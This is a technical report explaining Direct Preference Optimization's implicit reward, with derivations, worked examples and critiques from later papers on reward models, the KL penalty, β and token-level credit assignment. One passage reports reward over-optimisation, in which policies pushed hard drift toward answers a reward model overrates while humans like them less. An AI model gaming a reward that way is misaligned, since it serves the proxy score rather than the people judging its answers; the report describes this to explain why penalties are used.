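# The Implicit Reward in Direct Preference Optimization and Its Accuracy in Very Large Language Models

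## What are preference training, reward models and credit assignment?

Preference training teaches a language model from judgements about which of two answers is better. It usually comes after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and has learned from examples how to answer requests. The classical method uses a second model, the reward model, to score answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes answers and training adjusts it to raise their scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the language model directly on the judgements, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

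They mean the subtitle of their paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", fairly literally. A model trained with DPO and a frozen copy of the model it started from together define a score for any answer, called the implicit reward. To judge how good that score is, we need to know what an ordinary reward model does and what its scores are used for.

### The probability of an answer

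A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and whatever part of the answer already exists, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In reinforcement learning, a rule that gives each available action a probability is a policy, and here the policy is the language model under training. The probability of a whole answer follows by multiplication. The textbook by Lambert (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, has the standard form, which for an answer y of T tokens to a prompt x reads:

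$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_{<t} stands for all the tokens before it.

Products like this shrink fast. In lecture slides by Jurafsky, a model that looks only one word back gives the sentence "I want english food" a probability of 0.000031. A 2,000-token answer in which every token has probability one half has a probability near 10^-602, far below the limit of ordinary double-precision arithmetic, which is around 10^-308. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms. The log of a product is the sum of the logs, so the same answer has a log-probability of 2,000 × ln 0.5, or about −1,386.

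The sum also lets us compare the policy with a second model on the same answer, token by token. The second model is normally the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training. A token's log-ratio is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. It is positive if training has made the token more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. The log-ratio of the whole answer is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so small shifts add up. If the policy makes each of 2,000 tokens 1 percent more likely, the whole answer becomes about 440 million times more likely, a log-ratio of roughly 20.

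### From preference pairs to a reward model

The classical pipeline has three stages. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already described its core, which is to fit a reward model to human choices and then apply reinforcement learning against that model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, describes the version that textbooks usually present.

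The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The resulting model can follow instructions and normally serves as the reference model in later stages.

The second stage starts with preference pairs, each consisting of one prompt, two answers, and a label that marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. Rafailov and colleagues point out that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for DPO and its relatives now use a strong language model to rate the answers instead of human labelers.

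Human labels are noisy. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. If they err independently, the best accuracy any scoring method could reach against a single fresh label is between 73 percent, if some pairs are obvious and the rest are coin flips, and 84 percent, if all pairs are equally hard. A reward model's accuracy can therefore look disappointing partly because of noise in the labels.

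Getting from pairs to scores takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which also serves to infer the strength of sports teams from their results. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring one answer to another is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

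where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}) is the logistic function. Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance. A lead of 1 means 73 percent, a lead of 2 means 88 percent and a lead of 3 means 95 percent.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, called the margin. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, so preference pairs determine the gaps between the scores of answers to a prompt but not their absolute level. The model also can't represent circular preferences, in which people mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no three numbers can be ordered that way. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation of human preferences that often works well, which seems about right.

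An explicit reward model is a network that estimates the hidden scores. Its makers usually start from the fine-tuned language model and remove the final layer, the one that turns the network's internal representation into next-token probabilities. In its place they put a small linear layer that outputs a single number. In the most common design this layer acts on the representation at the last token, by which point the network has processed the entire answer. Training then minimises

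$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where y_w is the chosen answer, y_l the rejected one, φ the parameters of the reward model, and the expectation is an average over the preference pairs. This is the negative log of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the label. The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2, 0.69 if the two tie, and 2.13 if the chosen answer trails by 2. Confident mistakes therefore cost the most.

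*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier study in this line of research, trained models to summarise Reddit posts and compared reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters. Each doubling of model size raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.8 percent, while each doubling of the data raised it by about 1.1 percent. But the reward models systematically favoured longer summaries. When a human edit improved a summary and also shortened it, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the edited version only 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 76.4 percent for human evaluators.

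The InstructGPT team used reward models of 6 billion parameters even for its 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computation and partly because training a reward model at 175 billion could be unstable. Separate reward models have thus had problems at large scale too, so a comparison with the implicit reward shouldn't treat them as a perfect standard.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

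In the third stage, the policy writes answers to new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT) and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning is necessary because answers are sampled as discrete tokens, and the score can't be differentiated through the sampling step.

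Training a policy to maximize the score alone would be dangerous, because the reward model has seen only a limited set of answers, and a policy optimized hard enough will drift towards odd ones that the reward model overrates. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* trained a range of policies against one reward model, allowing some to move further from the starting point than others, and asked people to judge the summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people liked them less and less while the predicted scores stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

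The standard remedy is to charge the policy for leaving the reference model. Writing π_θ for the policy with parameters θ, and π_ref for the reference model, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio between the policy and the reference model over answers that the policy itself writes. For a single answer, this amounts to replacing the reward model's score with

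$$r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The coefficient β sets the penalty, in reward points, for each unit of log-ratio. The log-ratio of the 2,000-token answer discussed earlier had grown to about 20, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is about 2 points, and the shift is worthwhile only if it raises the reward model's score by at least that much. A smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point to raise the score.

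Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have since turned the penalty off, because those models often train on rewards that a program can check, such as whether a final answer is correct. DPO can't turn it off, because it starts from the same penalised objective and its loss compares the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, which makes the reference model part of the reward itself. Many developers have trained models with DPO or one of its variants, and Lambert's examples include Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron 4.

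### Credit assignment

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training usually spreads the objective's KL penalty over the tokens but applies the reward model's score only once, at the end of the answer. This delay hardly matters for short answers but is a serious difficulty for long ones.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which tokens or steps in a response were responsible for its score. Suppose a model writes a 2,000-token solution to a maths problem, in 80 lines of about 25 tokens each, and drops a minus sign on line 31. The earlier lines are correct and the later ones follow properly from the mistake, but the final answer is wrong, so the whole solution gets a single score of 0. A method that applies this score evenly will make all 2,000 tokens less likely, although the mistake is in a line of about 25.

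Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, set out the standard way to make this precise. The value of a partly written answer is the total reward one can expect if the policy continues from there. With a score of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, the value is simply the chance of ending up correct. The advantage of a step is the change in value that the step brings about:

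$$A(s_t, a_t) = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here s_t is the prompt plus everything written so far, and a_t is the next token or step. The formula holds for every step before the last, because those steps earn no reward themselves. If the policy would finish correctly 70 percent of the time after line 30 but only 5 percent of the time after line 31, then line 31 has an advantage of −0.65, and the lines around it have advantages near zero. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured the advantages of steps in real solutions to a sample of competition problems and found a similar pattern, with most steps making little or no difference to the chance of success.

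Spreading one score evenly can still work. Over many sampled solutions, the harmless lines appear in both correct and wrong answers, so the pushes up and down partly cancel. Random variation in the training signal doesn't cancel, and longer answers tend to have more of it. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment methods, calls the even spread a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter answers.

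Answers have become much longer, though. The target summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* had fewer than 48 tokens. Zhang estimates that a typical answer from the InstructGPT period had about 500 tokens, and that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averaged about 23,000 on a 2025 mathematics competition. In one software engineering set-up that Zhang cites, agents that use tools averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If the penalty for a failed task is spread evenly, a wrong tool call on turn 3 receives the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

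PPO assigns credit with a value network, a model trained to estimate the value at each token, so that each token can have its own advantage. DPO has no value network, and its training labels apply only to whole answers.

DPO's implicit reward is a log-ratio multiplied by β, so it splits into one number for each token. Anyone who has the policy and the reference model can compute these numbers without further training. If they were good estimates of which tokens helped and which did harm, a value network might be unnecessary. That depends on whether the implicit reward is accurate enough in large models and long answers.

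## How is DPO's implicit reward derived from the policy and the reference model?

DPO starts from the same penalized objective that PPO maximizes in the classical pipeline. The optimal policy for that objective has an exact formula, which earlier work on reinforcement learning had already used. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, then trained the policy as if it were a reward model.

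### From the penalised objective to the DPO loss

Take one prompt x and any reward function r. The objective is to find the policy π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Dividing by −β turns this into the problem of minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Now define a sum over every possible answer,

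$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

and use it to build a new probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we rewrite the quantity to minimise in terms of π\*, it becomes KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x). The term log Z(x) does not depend on π, so the best policy is the one that minimises the KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so that policy is π\*.

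The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. When β is small, this multiplication has a very strong effect. A one-point lead in reward means that an answer is preferred only 73 percent of the time, but at β = 0.1 it multiplies that answer's odds against the other by e^10, or about 22,000.

Nobody can use this formula directly, because Z(x) has far too many terms. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^50 possible answers of just ten tokens. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

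$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term is the implicit reward, and it needs only two log-probabilities. The second term is as hard to compute as before, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels from the margin between two answers to the same prompt, which is all that the Bradley-Terry model needs:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

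The last step replaces the unknown π\* with the trainable policy π_θ. If we write each log-ratio as a difference of log-probabilities, the margin becomes

$$u_\theta = \beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big] - \beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Putting this margin into the ordinary loss for a reward model, again averaged over the preference pairs, gives the DPO loss:

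$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma(u_\theta)\big]$$

Each preference pair requires four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference model. The policy doesn't have to generate any responses during training.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, and β is 0.1.

| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | exp(r/β) | Product | Optimal policy | Implicit reward |
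|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.263 | −0.064 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.0693 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.316 | 0.005 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1386 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.421 | 0.074 |

The products add up to Z = 1.9, and dividing each by 1.9 gives the optimal policy. C started as the least likely answer and is now the most likely. The rewards that caused this are so small that, under the Bradley-Terry model, people would prefer C to A only 53.5 percent of the time.

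Each implicit reward is 0.064 below the true one. This shortfall is β log Z, or 0.1 × ln 1.9, which is also the highest value that the penalised objective can reach on this prompt. The optimal policy reaches it with an average reward of 0.080 minus a KL penalty of 0.016. The implicit reward therefore shows exactly how the answers to a prompt compare with each other, but not how good they are overall.

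If we add 5 points to all three true rewards, the optimal policy and every implicit reward stay the same. Scores for different prompts are therefore not comparable. A DPO model can pick the best of ten answers to one question, but keeping every answer in a dataset that scores above a threshold would make no sense, because the threshold would mean something different for each prompt. For this reason, *Reward Auditor* (2025), a method for testing reward models, ignores Z(x) only when it compares answers to the same prompt. Explicit reward models share this limitation.

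For the same reason, the sign of an implicit reward doesn't indicate an answer's quality. The implicit reward averaged over the reference model's own answers is −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) reports that when DPO follows supervised fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected answers both fall during training, while the margin between them grows.

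It is also easy to confuse the ranking by implicit reward with the ranking by probability. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the relation between the two as

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

If the reference model favours the rejected answer strongly enough, the optimal policy still favours it. In the three-answer example, raising β to 0.2 makes the optimal policy's probabilities 0.378, 0.320 and 0.302. The worst answer remains the most likely, although the implicit rewards still rank all three correctly.

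Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO is equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback only if the optimal policy prefers the answers that people prefer. That conclusion seems too strong, because the cancellation of Z(x) is an algebraic identity that holds for every pair of answers, and the reinforcement learning objective has the same optimum with the same defect, as they acknowledge. Their formula does show that a model can rank answers well and still tend to write the worse ones.

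### Does the log-ratio form exclude any rewards?

DPO's implicit reward must be a log-ratio of two probability distributions, whereas a network with a linear output layer can in principle assign any score to any answer. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this constraint does not limit which preferences the reward can represent.

They call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards give every preference pair the same probability and have the same optimal policy. The theorem states that every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π. To prove this, they take any reward in the class and subtract β log Z(x). By the inversion formula, the result has the required form. They also prove that each class contains only one such reward, because a second one would differ from it by a function of the prompt,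 and the probabilities of its policy could not also add up to 1.

The theorem requires that β be above zero and that the reference model give every possible answer a probability above zero. If the reference model gave an answer zero probability, the log-ratio for that answer could be undefined, and no finite reward could make its probability positive. Ordinary language models meet the second condition in theory, because the softmax function that turns their outputs into probabilities never produces an exact zero.

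This result shows only that a policy with the right implicit reward exists. A particular network may be unable to represent that policy, and training may not find it.

### What a training step does

Write r̂ for the implicit reward of the current policy. The gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

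A step against this gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The factor with σ is a weight between 0 and 1 that is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0.12 when the chosen answer's implicit reward is 2 higher than the rejected answer's, and 0.88 when it is 2 lower.

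Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate when they removed the weight. A drawback of the weight is that mislabeled pairs also get a high one, because they look just like pairs the model has failed to learn.

### What holds at the optimum and what holds after training

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a book on generative models that also covers DPO, points out that for any policy and reference model, the policy is the exact optimum of the penalised objective for its own implicit reward. This holds before and after training, even if the training data is meaningless, so it does not show whether the implicit reward agrees with human preferences.

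The derivation needs several more assumptions to establish that agreement. People's choices must follow the Bradley-Terry model, the pairs must cover the relevant answers with enough labels to determine the true preference probabilities, the policy must be able to represent the optimum, and training must reach it. A real training run meets none of these conditions exactly. Even with infinite data, the network's limits would remain.

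Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, constructed a case with three answers whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has one adjustable parameter, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so raising the first answer's probability lowers the second's. If nearly all the pairs compare the first answer with the third, DPO raises the first answer's probability to fit the labels, and the second's falls. The implicit reward then ranks the best answer last, and the policy's average true reward drops below the reference model's. This happens even with unlimited, clean labels and perfect optimization. Reinforcement learning on the same policy with an accurate separate reward model would have raised the average true reward.

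A policy with one parameter is an extreme case, but a real network also has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so some form of the constraint always applies. Which errors result depends on which pairs the dataset contains. Gopalan and colleagues also tested a modified loss with an extra adjustable number for each training answer. It beat DPO on all three models they tried, which had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. That suggests the problem isn't confined to toy examples, although the extra variables could help for other reasons.

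There is also evidence that the derivation can hold in real training. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward so they could measure both terms of the penalized objective. In a sweep of 22 runs across several methods, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, beating even a version of PPO that had access to the true reward. This is good evidence that DPO can optimize its objective, at least for a small model on an easy task. The experiment didn't test how accurately the implicit reward scores unfamiliar answers.

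### The case against the reparameterization

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that developers would do better without an implicit reward. Their standard is a policy that produces answers in proportion to human preference. If people prefer one answer to another 70 percent of the time, the policy should produce them in a ratio of 7 to 3.

DPO and a broad family of similar losses provably can't improve the policy on prompts where the reference model is weak while leaving it unchanged on prompts where the reference model already writes answers in the ideal ratio. This is because the loss depends on the policy only through its log-ratios to the reference model. For a 70 percent preference, the best implicit margin is ln(7/3), or 0.85, wherever the reference model starts. At β = 0.1, this means a gap of 8.5 between the two answers' log-ratios. If the reference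 model already writes the answers in the ideal ratio of 7 to 3, training would push that ratio to about 11,000 to 1.

They also proved that as β approaches zero, the DPO optimum puts all its probability on the best answer. In a test with three answers and ideal probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, DPO with a β of 0.00001 converged to the first answer alone, while their own method recovered the ideal probabilities.

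Both proofs are sound, but they count against the penalised objective more than against the implicit reward. Reinforcement learning with the same β and an accurate explicit reward model has the same optimum, so it would move just as far and collapse in the same way. This is a concern for a developer who wants varied answers, but may not be for one who wants the best answer every time.

Their argument about single labels is more specific to DPO. Many datasets contain only one label for each pair, so the observed preference is 100 percent, and no finite margin minimises the loss. The loss keeps falling as the probability of the rejected answer approaches zero, whatever the reference model and the value of β. An explicit reward model trained on single labels has the same incentive to widen its margins, but its scores are finite and PPO then applies a KL penalty when optimising them, whereas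 DPO has no such later stage.

In practice, DPO policies stay related to their reference models, which Hu and colleagues attribute to restraints such as early stopping and weight decay. The derivation assumes optimization without these restraints, so using them weakens the derivation's link to the classical pipeline. The size of an implicit margin therefore partly reflects when training stopped, not only how strongly people preferred the answer.

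Their alternative, EXPO, has no implicit reward. One version trains the policy's relative probabilities for each pair of answers towards a weighted average of the human preference and the reference model's relative probabilities. Hu and colleagues compared it with DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with its own. The raw win rates were 14.64 percent for EXPO and 14.62 percent for DPO. After a correction for answer length, they were 20.3 and 16.7 percent. These win rates compare the policies' answers, so they don't measure how well the implicit reward judges answers.

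### The two roles of β

The derivation suggests that the policy moves further from the reference model as β gets smaller. Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which sets a separate β for each pair, instead associates smaller values with tighter anchoring to the reference model.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, explains how both readings can seem right. Let Δ be the log-ratio of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, so the implicit margin is βΔ. In the loss, β sets how large a Δ corresponds to a given strength of preference. Kruzhilov shows that β equals the coefficient of the KL penalty divided by the amount of noise in the annotators' choices, two quantities that preference pairs alone can't separate. But β also multiplies the gradient. The slope of the loss with respect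 to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ), which is −β/2 at the start of training. At a fixed learning rate, cutting β to a tenth therefore also cuts the first update to a tenth.

To work out the combined effect, Kruzhilov supposes that learning on a pair effectively stops once the size of this slope falls below some threshold τ. Solving for Δ gives

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

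If β is below 2τ, the policy stays identical to the reference model. Above 2τ, Δ rises to a peak near β = 4.6τ and then declines. Kruzhilov found this pattern when training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The KL divergence from the reference model was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, and the policy hardly moved at the smallest values of β.

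Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW mostly hide the effect because they divide each update by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels the extra factor of β. In Kruzhilov's AdamW runs with Qwen3, the policy stayed close to the reference model when β was one millionth or less but learned clearly when β was 0.001. *GAW-PO* (2026) reports the opposite problem at more typical values of β. As β fell from 0.2 to 0.002 at a fixed learning rate, standard DPO did best near 0.02 and deteriorated quickly below that, which the paper attributes to overly aggressive optimization. The two results are compatible if the *GAW-PO* runs used an adaptive optimizer.

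The loss depends on β and Δ only through their product, so very different policies can have the same loss. Kruzhilov trained one model with β = 0.01 and another with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but one had moved about three times as far from the reference model in KL divergence, and their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points. Dividing the loss by β and subtracting a constant removes the problem without changing the optimum. With matched learning rates, Kruzhilov detected no significant difference in benchmark scores between the original and modified losses over eight paired runs, so the change isn't a better training method in itself. All these experiments trained only a small set of added weights on models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters, so we can't tell from them how strong the effect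 is in much larger models.

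## What does the implicit reward say about each token?

The derivation of DPO treats a whole answer as one decision. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out, this leaves the credit for individual tokens implicit. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* shows that, for an optimal policy, each token's share of the implicit reward, β times its log-ratio, is the token's advantage. A real dataset of preference pairs may not be enough to determine those advantages.

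### Writing an answer as a series of decisions

In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far, s_t, is the state and the next token, a_t, is the action. Adding the token to the text deterministically gives the next state. The answer ends when the model produces a special end token, and there is no reward after that.

Each action can earn a reward r(s_t, a_t), and the answer's reward is the sum of these. This also works when people judge only finished answers, as they usually do, because we can always assign the entire reward to the last token and zero to the others, as Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) note in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*.

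Three quantities describe how well things are going partway through an answer, and all of them refer to the penalised objective from which DPO starts:

- The value V\*(s) is the highest total that any policy can expect from state s onward, counting future rewards and subtracting the KL penalty on future tokens.
- The Q-function Q\*(s, a) is the total from writing token a in state s and continuing optimally. It equals r(s, a) + V\*(s′), where s′ is the state that a leads to.
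- The advantage A\*(s, a) is Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s).

*From $r$ to $Q^*$* also adds β log π_ref(a | s) to the Q-function. This report omits that term, which changes neither the values nor the optimal policy and makes the link between advantages and log-ratios more direct.

### The log-ratio as an advantage

Choosing the next token is the same mathematical problem as choosing a whole answer, except that Q\* takes the place of the reward and the current state takes the place of the prompt. The solution therefore has the same form:

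$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\beta}\right), \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_{a} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

Taking the logarithm and writing out Q\* gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The right-hand side is A\*(s_t, a_t), so at the optimum, a token's implicit reward is its immediate reward plus the change in value it causes.

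If we add this up over an answer, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. The value after the last token is zero, which leaves

$$\sum_{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(x,y) - V^*(x)$$

V\*(x) is the value of the prompt alone and equals β log Z(x) from the original derivation. It cancels from the margin between two answers as before, so the token-level account leads to the same DPO loss. Blondel and colleagues show that the relation between Q\* and V\* follows from the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of an answer into next-token probabilities. The token-level account is therefore a restatement of the original theory, so it needs no further assumptions about language models, and using it doesn't extract more information from the data.

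When the whole reward comes at the end, every earlier token has r = 0, so the implicit rewards of the first t tokens sum to V\*(s_t) − V\*(x). An ideal DPO model would therefore give us a value estimate at every point in the answer, up to a constant, without a value network.

*From $r$ to $Q^*$* also proves that token rewards and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one. The proof works backwards from the ends of answers, where Q\* equals the final reward, and relies on a growing text never returning to an earlier state. Any language model's logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities, are therefore an optimal Q-function for some reward. This holds even for an untrained network, as does the whole-answer version of the result. According to the paper, the training data determines how close the learned advantages come to those of the true reward.

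### Different token rewards with the same optimum

Subtracting one value and adding another is an example of potential-based shaping. This technique adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step, where the potential Φ is any function of the state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this never changes which policy is optimal. Apart from rescaling the reward, it is the only kind of change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further assumptions about the task. The log-ratio is the reward r shaped with V\* as the potential.

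Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) report in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that Ng and colleagues had already singled out V\* as a particularly desirable potential. Shaping with V\* puts all the information about the future into the immediate reward, so an agent can act well without looking ahead.

Shaping also means that preferences between complete answers can't reveal the original token rewards. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, explain more generally that several reward functions may fit such data equally well, even with infinite data, and that this is harmless if they all lead to the same result in the intended use. It is harmless for the log-ratios, because two sets of token rewards that give every complete answer the same total have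 the same optimal policy and hence the same log-ratios. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, accordingly treat the log-ratios as one standard way of dividing up the reward, reproducible for a given policy and reference model, without claiming that it is the only valid one.

The cancellation requires both answers to start from the same prompt and to finish. If a training program cuts off long answers at a maximum length, the value at the cut isn't zero and stays in the sum, so a preference based only on the rewards earned so far would no longer match the implicit margin. Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two unfinished paths through a grid. Both lose 2 points, but one is 4 points worse than the best possible route and the other matches it.

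### An example with two tokens

Suppose every answer consists of two tokens. The first is A or B, and the second is C or D. The reference model gives each option a probability of one half, and β is 1. The answer AC has a reward r of ln 3, or about 1.099, so exp(r) = 3. AD, BC and BD each have a reward of 0, so exp(r) = 1. Each answer receives its reward at the second token.

Each answer has a reference probability of 0.25, so Z = 0.25 × (3 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5. The optimal policy writes AC half the time and each of the others one sixth of the time. It therefore starts with A two thirds of the time, and after A it writes C three quarters of the time.

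| Token | Optimal probability | r | Value before | Value after | Token's implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.667 | 0 | 0.405 | 0.693 | 0.288 |
| B | 0.333 | 0 | 0.405 | 0 | −0.405 |
| C after A | 0.750 | 1.099 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.405 |
| D after A | 0.250 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| C after B | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D after B | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can compute each implicit reward from either the probabilities or the values. For A, the log-ratio is ln(0.667/0.5) = 0.288, and the change in value is 0.693 − 0.405 = 0.288.

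A has a positive implicit reward even in the answer AD, which is no better than BC or BD. This makes sense because the good answer, AC, is still possible after A, and D rules it out. C has an implicit reward of 0.405 after A but zero after B, so a token's implicit reward depends on the tokens before it.

The split doesn't depend on where we place the reward. If we give A the 1.099 points, take them away if D follows, and give C nothing, all four answers keep their totals. The value after A falls from 0.693 to −0.405, but A's implicit reward is still 0.288 (1.099 − 0.405 − 0.405, allowing for rounding), and C's is still 0.405.

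### How this advantage differs from the usual one

The value used for credit assignment in the minus-sign example was the chance that the policy would finish a maths problem correctly. V\* is a different quantity. If we apply its formula repeatedly until the end of the answer, we get

$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{R}{\beta}\right) \,\Big|\, s\right]$$

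where R is the total reward still to come and the average is over the ways in which the reference model might continue. When β is small, the exponential gives the best continuations nearly all the weight.

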